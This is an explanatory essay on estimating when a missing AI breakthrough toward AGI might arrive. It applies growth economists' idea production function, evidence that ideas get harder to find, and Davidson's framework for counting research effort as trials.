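# Idea production models and the wait for a missing AI breakthrough

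## The missing breakthrough and why its arrival might be measured in research effort

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Some AI researchers expect present methods to reach AGI with more computing power, more data and ordinary engineering. These methods centre on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then trained further on particular kinds of task. Other researchers believe in a missing breakthrough, an undiscovered idea that AI methods need to reach general intelligence.

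People in the second group also need to ask how long the wait will be. Nobody can examine the missing idea directly, but growth economists have long modelled how research produces ideas in general. One way to estimate the wait, based on their models, is to count the research people do rather than the years that pass. Using the models this way takes some extra assumptions, because they describe a steady flow of many ideas and the missing breakthrough may be a single idea.

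### Who thinks an idea is missing

The best-known believer in a missing breakthrough is probably Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award and founded AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to language models. He told a press briefing in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough would come from "world models", as Jo (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*. A world model predicts how an action will change the physical world, so it can plan a series of actions toward a goal. LeCun thinks language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video but have no reliable understanding of cause and effect. He granted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training. He also said at the event that outside mathematics and software, today's AI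 only replays knowledge that humans have already built up, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

LeCun also compares the amount of data that models and children take in, in a recorded interview reported by the Chinese news item *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (IT之家, 2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word), which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, 30 trillion tokens come to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which makes 115 terabytes. So the child has taken in about as much raw data by eye as the model has from text, and LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But developers can train models on video too, so LeCun's case for a new idea also depends on the claim that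 the present kind of model would not learn cause and effect from video either, which counting bytes cannot establish.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks AGI needs different things. In late 2025 he described language models as "like a dress rehearsal" for AGI, in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). An essay he wrote that September, summarized in Simanaitis' *Rethinking A.I. Part 2* (2025), lists what AGI would need: proper world models, some core knowledge at the start instead of learning everything from scratch, and "neurosymbolic" systems, which join neural networks to programs that work with explicit symbols and rules. Marcus argued in a 2026 interview, Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, that AI companies have quietly begun to use symbolic methods already. If he is right, the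 missing piece may be a good way to combine known parts. LeCun is also building a specific design, so both men have a candidate for the breakthrough, but it is uncertain whether either will work.

Tsvi defends a stronger version of this view in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with a colleague who expects AGI soon. Tsvi argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormously rich search, and that humans so far have few of them. The colleague answers that AI companies have changed their methods twice, in 2022, when they began training models on human judgments of their answers, and in 2024, when they began training them on problems whose answers a machine can grade. The colleague also argues that researchers who fail can try again, so they can fix one shortcoming after another. This reply is strong if the shortcomings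 are separate but weaker if they share one deep cause, and the two debaters disagree about whether they do.

Some of the evidence in that debate is out of date, particularly the claim that language models cannot prove new theorems. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI system Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day, according to the same report.

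Commentators disagree about whether such a result shows that nothing is missing. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls it "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. Alpöge guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied on Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson in remarks quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the methods should carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Both link the success to checkable tasks, but they disagree about how much other work, including AI research, can be checked as mathematics can. Marcus also wrote,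 in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), that the system behind an earlier batch of OpenAI's mathematical results could be a real step toward AGI or could have no generality at all.

OpenAI has given the plainest denial that anything is missing. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that the term had become marketing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In October he shortened his forecast for it from three to five years to two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he had named computing power as the largest bottleneck.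 A short forecast is not quite a denial, though, because someone can believe that an idea is missing and still expect a researcher to find it next year.

### Why years are a poor measure of the search

Forecasts of this kind are usually given in years, and technologists have a poor record with them. Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and they kept saying so every year for decades. Meeting those expectations took nearly thirty more years and, in his words, "a completely different technology". This one case doesn't justify using thirty years as a rule of thumb for the next missing idea, because Pieraccini chose it for its failed forecasts and because the amount of research done in a year varies.

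A field with a hundred researchers takes a year to do a hundred researcher-years of work, while a field with a hundred thousand takes about nine hours. If discoveries get closer as people try things, then a wait of thirty years means little unless we also know how many people were trying.

Research effort is the amount of input going into research at a given time. Analysts measure it in researchers, spending, computing power or some mix of these. Suppose a laboratory employs 50 researchers at a cost of $20 million a year, then starts spending another $80 million a year on computers for their experiments. Its effort has grown fivefold if measured in dollars but hasn't changed if measured in researchers. Counting researchers will also become more misleading as AI systems take over parts of the research.

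Cumulative research effort is all the effort up to a given date. If a field has 100 researchers in its first year and doubles every year, its first four years bring 1,500 researcher-years in total (100 + 200 + 400 + 800), and the fifth year alone brings 1,600. The fifth year is then a fifth of the time spent searching but more than half of the effort. In any field that grows at a steady rate, each doubling period contains about as much research as all the years before it. Because most of the effort is recent, a long record of failure may be weaker evidence than it appears.

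### Hazard and elasticity

To estimate a waiting time from research effort, a forecaster must relate the amount of searching to the chance of success. Forecasters usually do this with the hazard, which is the chance that the discovery comes in the next small step, given that it has not come yet. The step can be a year or a quantity of research.

Suppose the hazard is 1 percent for every 10,000 researcher-years. A field of 1,000 people needs ten years to do that much work, so it has a 1 percent chance of finding the idea within a decade. A field of 100,000 people does that much work ten times a year. Its chance of failing is about 90 percent over one year (0.99^10) and 37 percent over a decade, which gives it a 63 percent chance of finding the idea within the decade. The idea is equally hard to find in both cases, and a forecaster who looked only at calendar time could not account for the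 difference. Tom Davidson, a researcher whose forecast of AGI is the best-known work of this kind, counts researcher-years and computing power as well as calendar time.

The example assumes that a hundred times as many people make a hundred times as much progress. This overstates the gain, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments cannot start until others have finished. Economists measure the size of this effect with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity of progress with respect to research effort is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only about 41 percent, because the rate grows with the square root of the effort.

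The gap widens when the number of researchers changes a lot. At an elasticity of 1, a year of work by a hundred thousand researchers equals a thousand years of work by a hundred. At 0.5, it equals about 32 years of work by a hundred. Years are a bad measure of the search in either case, but so is a raw count of researchers unless the forecaster corrects it for crowding.

### More searchers, harder ideas

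Intuitively, the next big idea should come sooner than the last one did, because more people search each year, with more money and better machines. It is also intuitive that researchers find the easy ideas first, so an idea that everyone has missed so far should take more work than the ones they already have. This effect is separate from crowding, which slows down people who work at the same time and would do so even if every idea were equally hard. The loss of easy ideas would slow down later researchers even if there were few of them.

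Both intuitions are plausible, but forecasting the wait requires numbers. Suppose the last breakthrough took 100 researchers ten years, or 1,000 researcher-years, and the next will take 2,000. If the field now has 200 researchers, the wait is ten years again, and with 400 it drops to five. But if the next breakthrough takes 8,000 researcher-years, even 400 researchers will need twenty years. These calculations ignore crowding. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the growth in researchers and the growing difficulty of ideas have usually cancelled out, so that advances arrive at a roughly steady pace. He expects AI to beat that pace because its workforce has grown so fast. Whether he is right depends on how fast research effort and the difficulty of ideas are growing, and researchers can try to measure both.

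### Finding the idea and scaling it up

AGI would arrive some time after the missing idea is discovered, because others would first have to notice that the idea matters, then build and train large systems around it. A forecast of AGI has to add this delay to the forecast date of the discovery. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander points out that five years passed between the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and ChatGPT, the first commercial success built on it. He attributes most of that time to scaling up. He expects the next delay to be much shorter because the companies already own the computers, so any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new idea could immediately give it enough computing power.

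That seems right for an idea that runs on the same chips and learns from the same data, but it is less clear for the kind of system LeCun has in mind. A robot's model of the physical world may need recordings of actions and their results, which a company that has spent years collecting text may not have. Alexander himself also thinks that the leading laboratories will not risk a new approach while language models still improve with scale, so a sound idea could go unused for years after publication. On his list of landmarks, 43 years separate the multi-layer neural network (1967) from modern deep learning (2010).

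Idea production models estimate only when the breakthrough will be discovered. If such a model puts the breakthrough in 2032 and scaling it up takes three more years, AGI arrives in 2035, but the three-year figure has to come from a separate estimate. If LeCun's design or Marcus's combination of methods turns out to be right, somebody has already had the central idea, and most of the remaining wait is for testing and scaling, which a count of research effort toward an unknown discovery does not measure.

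## The idea production function and the evidence that ideas get harder to find

Growth economists use an equation called the idea production function to relate the speed at which technology improves to the number of researchers and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They developed it to explain why income per person in the United States has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Ideas are central to their explanation because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A factory that hires a second worker must buy a second machine, but both machines can use the same design.

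### Romer's assumption and why Jones dropped it

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model of growth, which later won him a Nobel Prize, in which firms pay researchers to produce ideas. He assumed that a fixed number of researchers raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage every year. If A is the level of technology, meaning the stock of ideas, and S is research effort, his assumption is

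dA/dt = δ S A

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive researchers are. Suppose 1,000 researchers raise A by 2 percent a year. When A is 100 they add 2 units a year, and when A reaches 200 the same number of people add 4. Each researcher adds twice as much because there are twice as many ideas to build on, so growth can continue at 2 percent forever without more researchers.

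But the same assumption implies that 2,000 researchers would raise A by 4 percent a year and 5,000 would raise it by 10 percent. The number of scientists and engineers in American research had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, yet productivity was not growing any faster. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) concluded that Romer's prediction did not fit the record of the industrialized economies and proposed a modified equation. Romer had considered that a larger stock of ideas might make discovery harder, but he saw no sign of it in recent history.

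Romer's version also gives a strange result when the number of researchers keeps growing. Jones (1998) points out in *Growth* that income growth then accelerates without limit. If the number of researchers rises by 1 percent a year, the growth rate itself rises by 1 percent a year, from 2 percent to 2.02 percent and so on, and after a few centuries the economy doubles every few years.

### The equation and its parameters

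Jones kept Romer's framework but let the data decide how strongly existing ideas help with new ones. His equation, with a second parameter for crowding, is

dA/dt = δ S^λ A^(1−β)

Setting λ = 1 and β = 0 gives Romer's version again.

The duplication parameter, λ, is the elasticity of progress with respect to research effort, holding the stock of existing ideas fixed. It is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

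The fishing-out parameter, β, measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as A rises. The name compares researchers to people fishing in a pond who catch the easy fish first. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

(dA/dt)/A = δ S^λ A^(−β)

Suppose A doubles while the number of researchers stays the same. If β = 0, the growth rate does not change. If β = 1, it halves, because the researchers add as many units a year as before, but to a total twice as large. If β = 2, the growth rate falls to a quarter, and the researchers add only half as many units a year. If β were below zero, percentage gains would get easier as A grows.

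Many papers write the last term as A^φ instead of A^(1−β), which is equivalent when β = 1 − φ. Jones (2021) acknowledges switching between the two forms in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Romer's assumption is φ = 1. When φ is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help researchers add new ones, but not enough to keep the percentage gain constant. When φ is negative, earlier discoveries make even the absolute gains smaller. Readers comparing papers have to check the notation, because a β of 0.2 and a φ of 0.8 are the same estimate. Jones also writes R for the number of researchers at one time, which is S here.

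### Steady growth

The equation gives a simple answer to how fast technology improves when research effort grows at a steady rate. Write g_S for the growth rate of research effort and g_A for the growth rate of technology, so that

g_A = δ S^λ A^(−β)

For g_A to stay constant, the right-hand side has to stay constant too. More researchers push it up through S^λ, and harder ideas pull it down through A^(−β). Raising a growing quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power, so S^λ grows at the rate λ g_S, while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β g_A. The two effects cancel when λ g_S = β g_A, which means

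g_A = λ g_S / β

If research effort grows by 6 percent a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3, technology growth settles at 2 percent a year. When technology grows faster than that, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than research effort, and growth slows. When technology grows more slowly, research effort rises faster than the difficulty, and growth speeds up. So the growth rate moves toward λ g_S / β, provided β is above zero.

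The formula also implies that a field with a constant number of researchers keeps making progress, but at a percentage rate that falls toward zero. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because the growth comes from research but lasts only while research effort keeps growing. Research effort can grow faster than the population for a long time as the share of people in research rises, but not forever. Jones attributes only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s to population growth, and about 0.7 points to the rising share of people in research.

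Growth can take a long time to settle at its steady rate. Suppose technology is improving by 2 percent a year in an economy whose steady rate is 1 percent. Jones calculates that growth takes 14 years to fall halfway to the steady rate if β is 3, but 203 years if β is 0.2. These times are inversely proportional to the steady rate, so with a β of 0.2, a field improving by 100 percent a year with a steady rate of 50 percent would get halfway there in about four years.

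### Progress as a function of cumulative effort

The case for measuring the search in research effort instead of years also follows from the equation if there is no crowding. Set λ = 1:

dA/dt = δ S A^(1−β)

Cumulative research effort, R, grows each year by that year's effort, so dR/dt = S. Dividing one rate by the other gives the gain in technology from each extra unit of research:

dA/dR = δ A^(1−β)

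Research effort at each moment has dropped out, and so has time. To solve the equation, collect the terms in A on one side:

A^(β−1) dA = δ dR

Integrating both sides, for β above zero, gives

A^β / β = δ R + a constant

The constant depends on how much technology the field had before anyone began counting. If that was negligible, or if R has since become large, the constant hardly matters and

A = (β δ R)^(1/β)

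So A is proportional to R^(1/β). A field that does 10,000 researcher-years of work reaches the same level of technology whether it has 10,000 researchers for one year or 1,000 for ten years.

In a field with β = 2, the level of technology A is proportional to the square root of cumulative research effort R, so each doubling of A requires four times the cumulative effort. If the field has done 1,000 researcher-years of work so far, the total must reach 4,000 for the first doubling, 16,000 for the second and 64,000 for the third. With 1,000 researchers, these doublings take 3, 12 and 48 years.

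If the field's research effort instead doubles every year, and always has, its cumulative effort R also doubles every year. R then quadruples every two years, so technology doubles every two years for as long as the expansion lasts. This agrees with the formula for steady growth, which divides the growth rate of effort by β, here 2. Ideas are equally hard to find in both cases, but the third doubling of technology takes 48 years with a constant staff and two years with a growing one.

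With crowding, the speed of the work matters again. A forecaster can still use a running total, but only after correcting each year's effort for crowding, which at λ = 0.5 means taking its square root. A thousand researchers working for ten years then count for about 316 units, while 10,000 researchers working for one year count for only 100. In the field that doubles its effort every year, technology would take four years to double instead of two.

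### How Bloom and colleagues measured the decline

The formulas are of little use without a value for β. The best-known attempt to measure it is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. On Romer's assumption, this ratio should stay constant. If it falls as A rises, β is above zero.

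They calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. This is the number of people the money could have hired if all of it had gone on salaries, not a headcount. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry whose research budget rises from $20 million to $80 million while scientists' salaries rise from $20,000 to $80,000. Its effective number of researchers stays at 1,000, even if half of the money goes on equipment. By this measure, a laboratory that pays 50 researchers a total of $20 million and spends $80 million on computers has 250 effective researchers.

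The most famous case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued at much the same pace for decades despite diminishing returns to research. By 2014, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If ideas had not become harder to find (β = 0), an 18-fold rise in research effort would have raised the growth of chip density from 35 percent a year to 630 percent.

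With λ = 1, β is the annual rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of A. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while density grew by 35 percent, so β is about 0.2. That is low for such a famous example of diminishing returns. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, a rise of several millionfold. Each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the one before, which compounds to a roughly 18-fold increase in research over the 21 doublings.

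Farm crops are at the other extreme, with a β of 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Yields of the main American crops grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research aimed at raising them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, according to a summary of the results in the magazine Asterisk. Yields less than doubled in that time. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, and Jones puts β at about 3.

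| Case | β, if λ = 1 | φ | Cumulative effort needed to double A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.15 times the total so far |
| US productivity | 3 | −2 | 8 times |
| Corn and soybean yields | 6 to 7 | −5 to −6 | 64 to 128 times |

The last column follows from A being proportional to R^(1/β), so doubling A requires multiplying R by 2^β. A forecaster who knows only that ideas get harder to find cannot tell whether the next doubling of A needs 15 percent more research or a hundred times more.

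Some of the numbers also depend on how the economists counted research. An early conference draft by Bloom, Jones and colleagues put the increase for Moore's law at 75-fold instead of 18-fold. If it applied to the same years, the larger figure would raise β only from about 0.2 to about 0.3, because changing the total increase changes the annual growth rate much less. The crop estimates are less stable. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) repeats the calculations with a faster-growing wage series, in case the average college graduate had become less able as more people went to college. Corn then has a β of 6.4 under one definition of relevant research and 3.8 under another, while the figure for the whole economy is 2.5. Cotton has the only negative β in the table, under one of the definitions, meaning that percentage gains became easier.

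All these values of β assume λ = 1, and data on steady growth cannot test that assumption because the formula g_A = λ g_S / β contains only the ratio of the two parameters. If λ is really 0.5, the estimate of β for the American economy falls from about 3 to about 1.5, and the equation fits the record equally well. The two pairs of values give the same forecast while research effort keeps growing at its old rate, but different forecasts if that rate changes. The choice of λ therefore matters when forecasting a field whose research effort is growing unusually fast.

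### Harder to find or harder to sell

Bloom and colleagues measured technology by its results, such as crop yields and economic productivity, but a good idea can fail to improve those results for reasons unrelated to research. An article in Asterisk gives the hypothetical example of breeders who keep developing better seeds, which farmers don't buy because they haven't heard of them or think they are too risky. Yields on farms would stagnate, and the economists would wrongly conclude that breeders had run out of ideas.

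*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for this objection. It links US patents to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021, and studies separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose over the period. A firm that increased its research spending by 10 percent obtained about 2.6 percent more patents at the start and 4.8 percent more by 2016. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but the growth that firms achieved for reasons other than their own patents declined.

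Patents can be trivial, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, which differ in wording from earlier patents but resemble later ones. The number of these per research dollar also rose. The Asterisk article concludes that the problem is in markets, and cites other research in which less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. On this account, American firms invent as well as they used to, but their inventions spread less.

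Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas too. Firms keep some inventions secret, and patent offices can change their standards. Among publicly listed firms, patents per research dollar fell, although breakthrough patents per dollar rose even there. Fort and colleagues adjusted research spending for inflation using consumer prices instead of researchers' wages, which understates the rise they found. Wages have grown faster than prices, so patents per effective researcher must have risen even more than patents per dollar.

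The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Bloom and colleagues ask whether a researcher produces the same percentage gain as before, while Fort and colleagues ask whether a research dollar produces the same number of patents. If each patent adds one unit to A and λ is 1, a constant number of patents per researcher corresponds to β = 1, not β = 0, because each new idea is a smaller percentage of a growing stock. A rising number of patents per researcher implies a β below 1. The patent data are therefore evidence against a β of 3 for ideas in general, but compatible with the 0.2 found for chips.

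The market explanation also fits chip density poorly, because manufacturers sold the denser chips and still needed 18 times as much research to keep up the pace. It fits crop yields and economy-wide productivity better, since both depend on what farmers and firms adopt. The patent data may be more relevant for someone waiting for a discovery rather than its economic effects, because researchers can find an idea years before anybody makes money from it.

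A different explanation is that research is organized worse than it used to be. Clancy lists several suspected causes, including companies' retreat from basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and the pressure to collect citations. In the equation, this would be a fall in δ, the general productivity of researchers, not an effect of A. Bloom and colleagues assume that δ is constant, so their method would count any such decline as fishing out. The distinction matters for forecasting because a new field with younger researchers and better-funded laboratories could avoid the organizational problems but not a real shortage of easy ideas.

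Evidence from science also suggests a slowdown, though less clearly than evidence from technology and business. Clancy reports that before the 1970s nearly 90 percent of science Nobel Prizes went to discoveries published in the preceding twenty years, and that the share is now about 50 percent. When scientists compared pairs of prize-winning discoveries, they did not clearly prefer those made in recent decades, even though many more people now do research. But prizes are few, committees have their own habits, and a discovery's importance may take decades to become clear.

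### The choice of output measure

Another objection is that percentages are the wrong way to measure progress. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepted that a given percentage gain is getting harder to achieve, but asked why that should be the benchmark. Clancy uses American corn as an example. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. As yields grew from about 100 bushels per acre to about 150, that annual gain fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. Breeders' productivity therefore held steady when measured in bushels but fell by a third when measured in percentages.

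The corn example corresponds to β = 1 in the equation, where constant effort brings constant absolute gains. Economists prefer percentages because they want to explain why incomes grow by a steady percentage, and a fixed annual gain in technology would not sustain that. The choice of measure matters less when β is above 1, as with Jones's figure of about 3 for the American economy, because absolute gains per researcher are then shrinking too. For chips, where β is 0.2, each researcher adds far more transistors than in the 1970s, even though the percentage gain per researcher has fallen.

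The value of β depends on how technology is measured, even when progress is expressed in percentages. Engineers could measure progress in chips by how narrow the transistors are instead of how many fit on a chip. Halving the width of a transistor quadruples the number that fit in the same area. Doubling fineness, the inverse of width, therefore takes as much research as two doublings of density, so β is 0.4 for fineness and 0.2 for density, although the history of the industry is the same. It therefore makes little sense to say ideas are "twice as hard to find" in one field as in another without checking that the two measures of technology are comparable.

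A more basic complaint is that measuring one technology misses the new technologies that replace it. The writers Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel argue that progress mostly comes from creating new categories. Instead of breeding faster horses, people invented cars. Research could then have diminishing returns within every technology without progress as a whole getting harder. Clancy replies that Bloom and colleagues' health figures measure years of life saved, an outcome that includes gains from antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy alike. Saving a year of life still takes more and more research, even as methods change. Firms can also move into any new technology that looks profitable, and they too need ever more research for the same percentage growth in sales, though sales depend on much besides research.

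Economists have built a similar idea into a rival theory of growth. In models such as Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998), a larger population develops more kinds of product, so the number of researchers working on each stays the same. Total research can then rise without faster growth, even if ideas for any one product get no harder to find. Jones objects that this works neatly only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to the population. Chips are also a counterexample, since research on that single product rose 18-fold without its growth rate rising. Neither objection rules out a new category of product that is much easier to improve than the one it replaces. A missing AI breakthrough might open up such a category, and the average over past technologies would then be a poor guide to later progress.

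The equation assumes that A is a power of cumulative research effort, but returns might diminish faster than any power law allows. For example, A might grow logarithmically, rising by a fixed amount each time cumulative effort doubles. Suppose a field has reached A = 10 after 1,000 researcher-years and gains one unit with every doubling of effort. Doubling A to 20 would take ten doublings of effort, or about a million researcher-years in total, compared with 8,000 under the power law with β = 3. Doubling A again, to 40, would take about a trillion researcher-years in total, compared with 64,000 under the power law.

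The two assumptions can look alike over a short history, when research effort has grown only a few times over. They are also easy to confuse because progress in computing is often measured in doublings, which is a logarithmic scale. If a forecaster counts doublings of A instead of units, the power law becomes logarithmic too, since each doubling of cumulative effort brings the same 1/β doublings of A. "Progress is logarithmic in research effort" can therefore describe either the standard equation or a much more pessimistic one, depending on the units of progress.

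## From a growing stock of ideas to the arrival of one discovery

The idea production function describes a stock of ideas that grows smoothly. It can predict when AI technology will have doubled, but not whether the missing breakthrough will be among the ideas behind the doubling. To get a waiting time from the function, a forecaster needs a linking assumption, a rule that turns growth in the level of technology into a chance of one particular discovery. Several rules are plausible, and they can give very different waits for the same β.

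### Three linking assumptions

The threshold assumption is that the discovery comes when the level of technology, A, reaches a value that nobody knows in advance. Suppose A is 100 now and the discovery will come at 400. A has to double twice, and if β is 2, the field's cumulative research effort has to rise 16-fold.

Under the equal-percentage assumption, every 1 percent gain in A has the same unknown chance of yielding the discovery. Growth in A from 100 to 200 is then as likely to produce the discovery as growth from 200 to 400.

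The equal-step assumption is that every unit added to A has the same unknown chance of producing the breakthrough. Growth from 200 to 400 adds twice as many units as growth from 100 to 200, so it is about twice as likely to do so if the chances are small.

The threshold assumption gives a forecast only when combined with a probability for each possible level of the threshold. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the threshold lies within the next ten doublings of A, and thinks each doubling is equally likely to contain it. The first doubling then has a 10 percent chance of success, and if the first nine fail, the tenth is certain to succeed. A forecaster who instead believes that each doubling has the same unknown chance of success will take nine failures as a sign that the chance is low, and will be more pessimistic about the tenth doubling than about the first. The two disagree because only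 the first forecaster assumes a level of A by which the discovery must have arrived.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson imagines a forecaster who assumes that AGI will take more than 10^20 computing operations to develop and is 90 percent sure that it will take no more than 10^40. Spreading the 90 percent evenly over the twenty tenfold steps puts 13.5 percent on the first three. If each step instead has the same unknown chance of success, the first three get more than 50 percent, because the chance must start high to leave only 10 percent beyond 10^40. Davidson recommends the even spread for anyone who has an end-point. One end-point he considers for AGI is the computing done by all nervous systems over evolution. It is hard to think of a similar ceiling on the researcher-years that an unknown insight could take, so the rest of this section mostly concerns the two assumptions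 about chances.

### Davidson's proof

Davidson shows that the equal-percentage assumption lets a forecaster work with cumulative research effort, R, without measuring A at all. His proof starts from the solution of the idea production function without crowding, for β above zero:

A = (β δ R)^(1/β)

If R rises by 1 percent, the new level of technology is

(β δ × 1.01 R)^(1/β) = 1.01^(1/β) × A

The multiplier 1.01^(1/β) does not depend on R, so a 1 percent rise in cumulative effort raises A by the same percentage whether the total goes from 100 researcher-years to 101 or from 1,000,000 to 1,010,000. That percentage is 2.01 percent when β = 0.5 and about 0.33 percent when β = 3. Under the equal-percentage assumption, equal percentage gains in A are equally likely to yield the discovery, so for any given β, every 1 percent rise in cumulative effort is equally likely to yield it.

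The same argument works for larger steps. Let k be the chance of the discovery per unit of ln A, so that a 1 percent gain in A has a chance of about k percent. The probability that the search still fails while cumulative effort rises from R₁ to R₂ is

(A₁/A₂)^k = (R₁/R₂)^(k/β)

The forecast depends on k and β only through the ratio k/β, which can be estimated directly from how much effort earlier searches took, without knowing β. A forecaster who instead estimates k separately, for example by counting how many major ideas came with each doubling of AI's algorithmic efficiency, has to divide by β, so the forecast then depends on β's disputed value.

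The proof fails if β is exactly zero, as Romer assumed. Each researcher-year then adds the same percentage to A, and so has the same chance of producing the discovery, however many came before it. Davidson also leaves out crowding and argues that including it would not change his results. This is right for a field that grows at a steady rate, because crowding then cuts the number of 1 percent steps by the same proportion every year, but it is only approximately right once the growth rate changes.

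### Three ways of counting researcher-years

In Davidson's framework, a trial is a fixed step of time or input that might yield AGI, and every trial has the same unknown chance of success. He compares three ways of defining a trial in terms of research. The table applies them to the field described earlier, which starts with 100 researchers and doubles every year.

| One trial is | Trials in year 2 (200 researchers) | Year 3 (400) | Year 4 (800) | Later years |
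|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | 200 | 400 | 800 | Doubling every year |
| A 1% step in the number of researchers within a year, counted up from one | 532 | 602 | 672 | 70 more every year |
| A 1% step in cumulative researcher-years | 110 | 85 | 77 | Settling at 70 a year |

The chance per trial differs from row to row, so only the trend along each row matters. Counting single researcher-years assumes no diminishing returns. Counting percentage steps within a year means that the thousandth researcher adds less than the tenth, but the count restarts every January, which assumes that the previous year's work used up none of the easy ideas. Counting percentage steps in the cumulative total allows for diminishing returns within and between years, but spreading the same amount of work over more years doesn't raise the chance of a discovery.

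Davidson prefers the cumulative count, mainly because it follows from the idea production function and the equal-percentage assumption. The within-year count has no simple connection to that function. Single researcher-years would be the right count if β were exactly zero, but he finds no empirical support for that value.

He adds that the equal-step assumption would also justify counting single researcher-years, but this is true only if β = 1, because the gain in A from one more researcher-year is δ A^(1−β), which is constant only at that value. With the β of 0.2 found for chips, each researcher-year adds 16 times as many units to A after cumulative effort doubles. With a β of 3, each adds 37 percent fewer after the same doubling.

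Davidson rejects the equal-step assumption because it makes each further 1 percent gain in A more likely than the last to contain AGI. His impression is that impressive breakthroughs do not become more frequent in this way, but nobody has measured whether they do. A stronger reason to prefer percentages is that A has no natural unit. For example, whether engineers measure chips by density or by fineness changes which absolute steps are equal, but not which percentage steps are.

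Davidson acknowledges a weakness in all three counts. Many people joined AI research because it was making progress, so the field's growth is evidence that the earlier work went well, but he counts the newcomers only as extra attempts.

### The wait when nobody knows the difficulty

The equation is not the only route to a waiting time. A forecaster can ignore A and assume a constant hazard, p, for each unit of research. The probability of no discovery after a total effort of R is then

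exp(−pR)

If the forecaster knows p, the chance of making the discovery per researcher-year, past failure does not affect the forecast. If p is one in a million, there is a 37 percent chance that the next million researcher-years will not produce the discovery, even after ten million without success.

In practice nobody knows p. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began a series of essays on such problems by asking how hard it is to build an economical fusion reactor, to settle the Goldbach conjecture about prime numbers, or to produce a machine superintelligence, as Cotton-Barratt put it. A forecaster can describe this kind of ignorance with a probability distribution over p. The most convenient is the gamma distribution, whose density is

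b^a p^(a−1) e^(−bp) / Γ(a)

Here a and b are positive numbers that the forecaster chooses, and Γ(a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The average value of p is a/b. To find the overall probability of failure, multiply exp(−pR) by this density and add up the results over all values of p:

(b^a / Γ(a)) ∫ p^(a−1) e^(−(b+R)p) dp

The integral equals Γ(a)/(b+R)^a, so

probability of no discovery by R = (b / (b+R))^a

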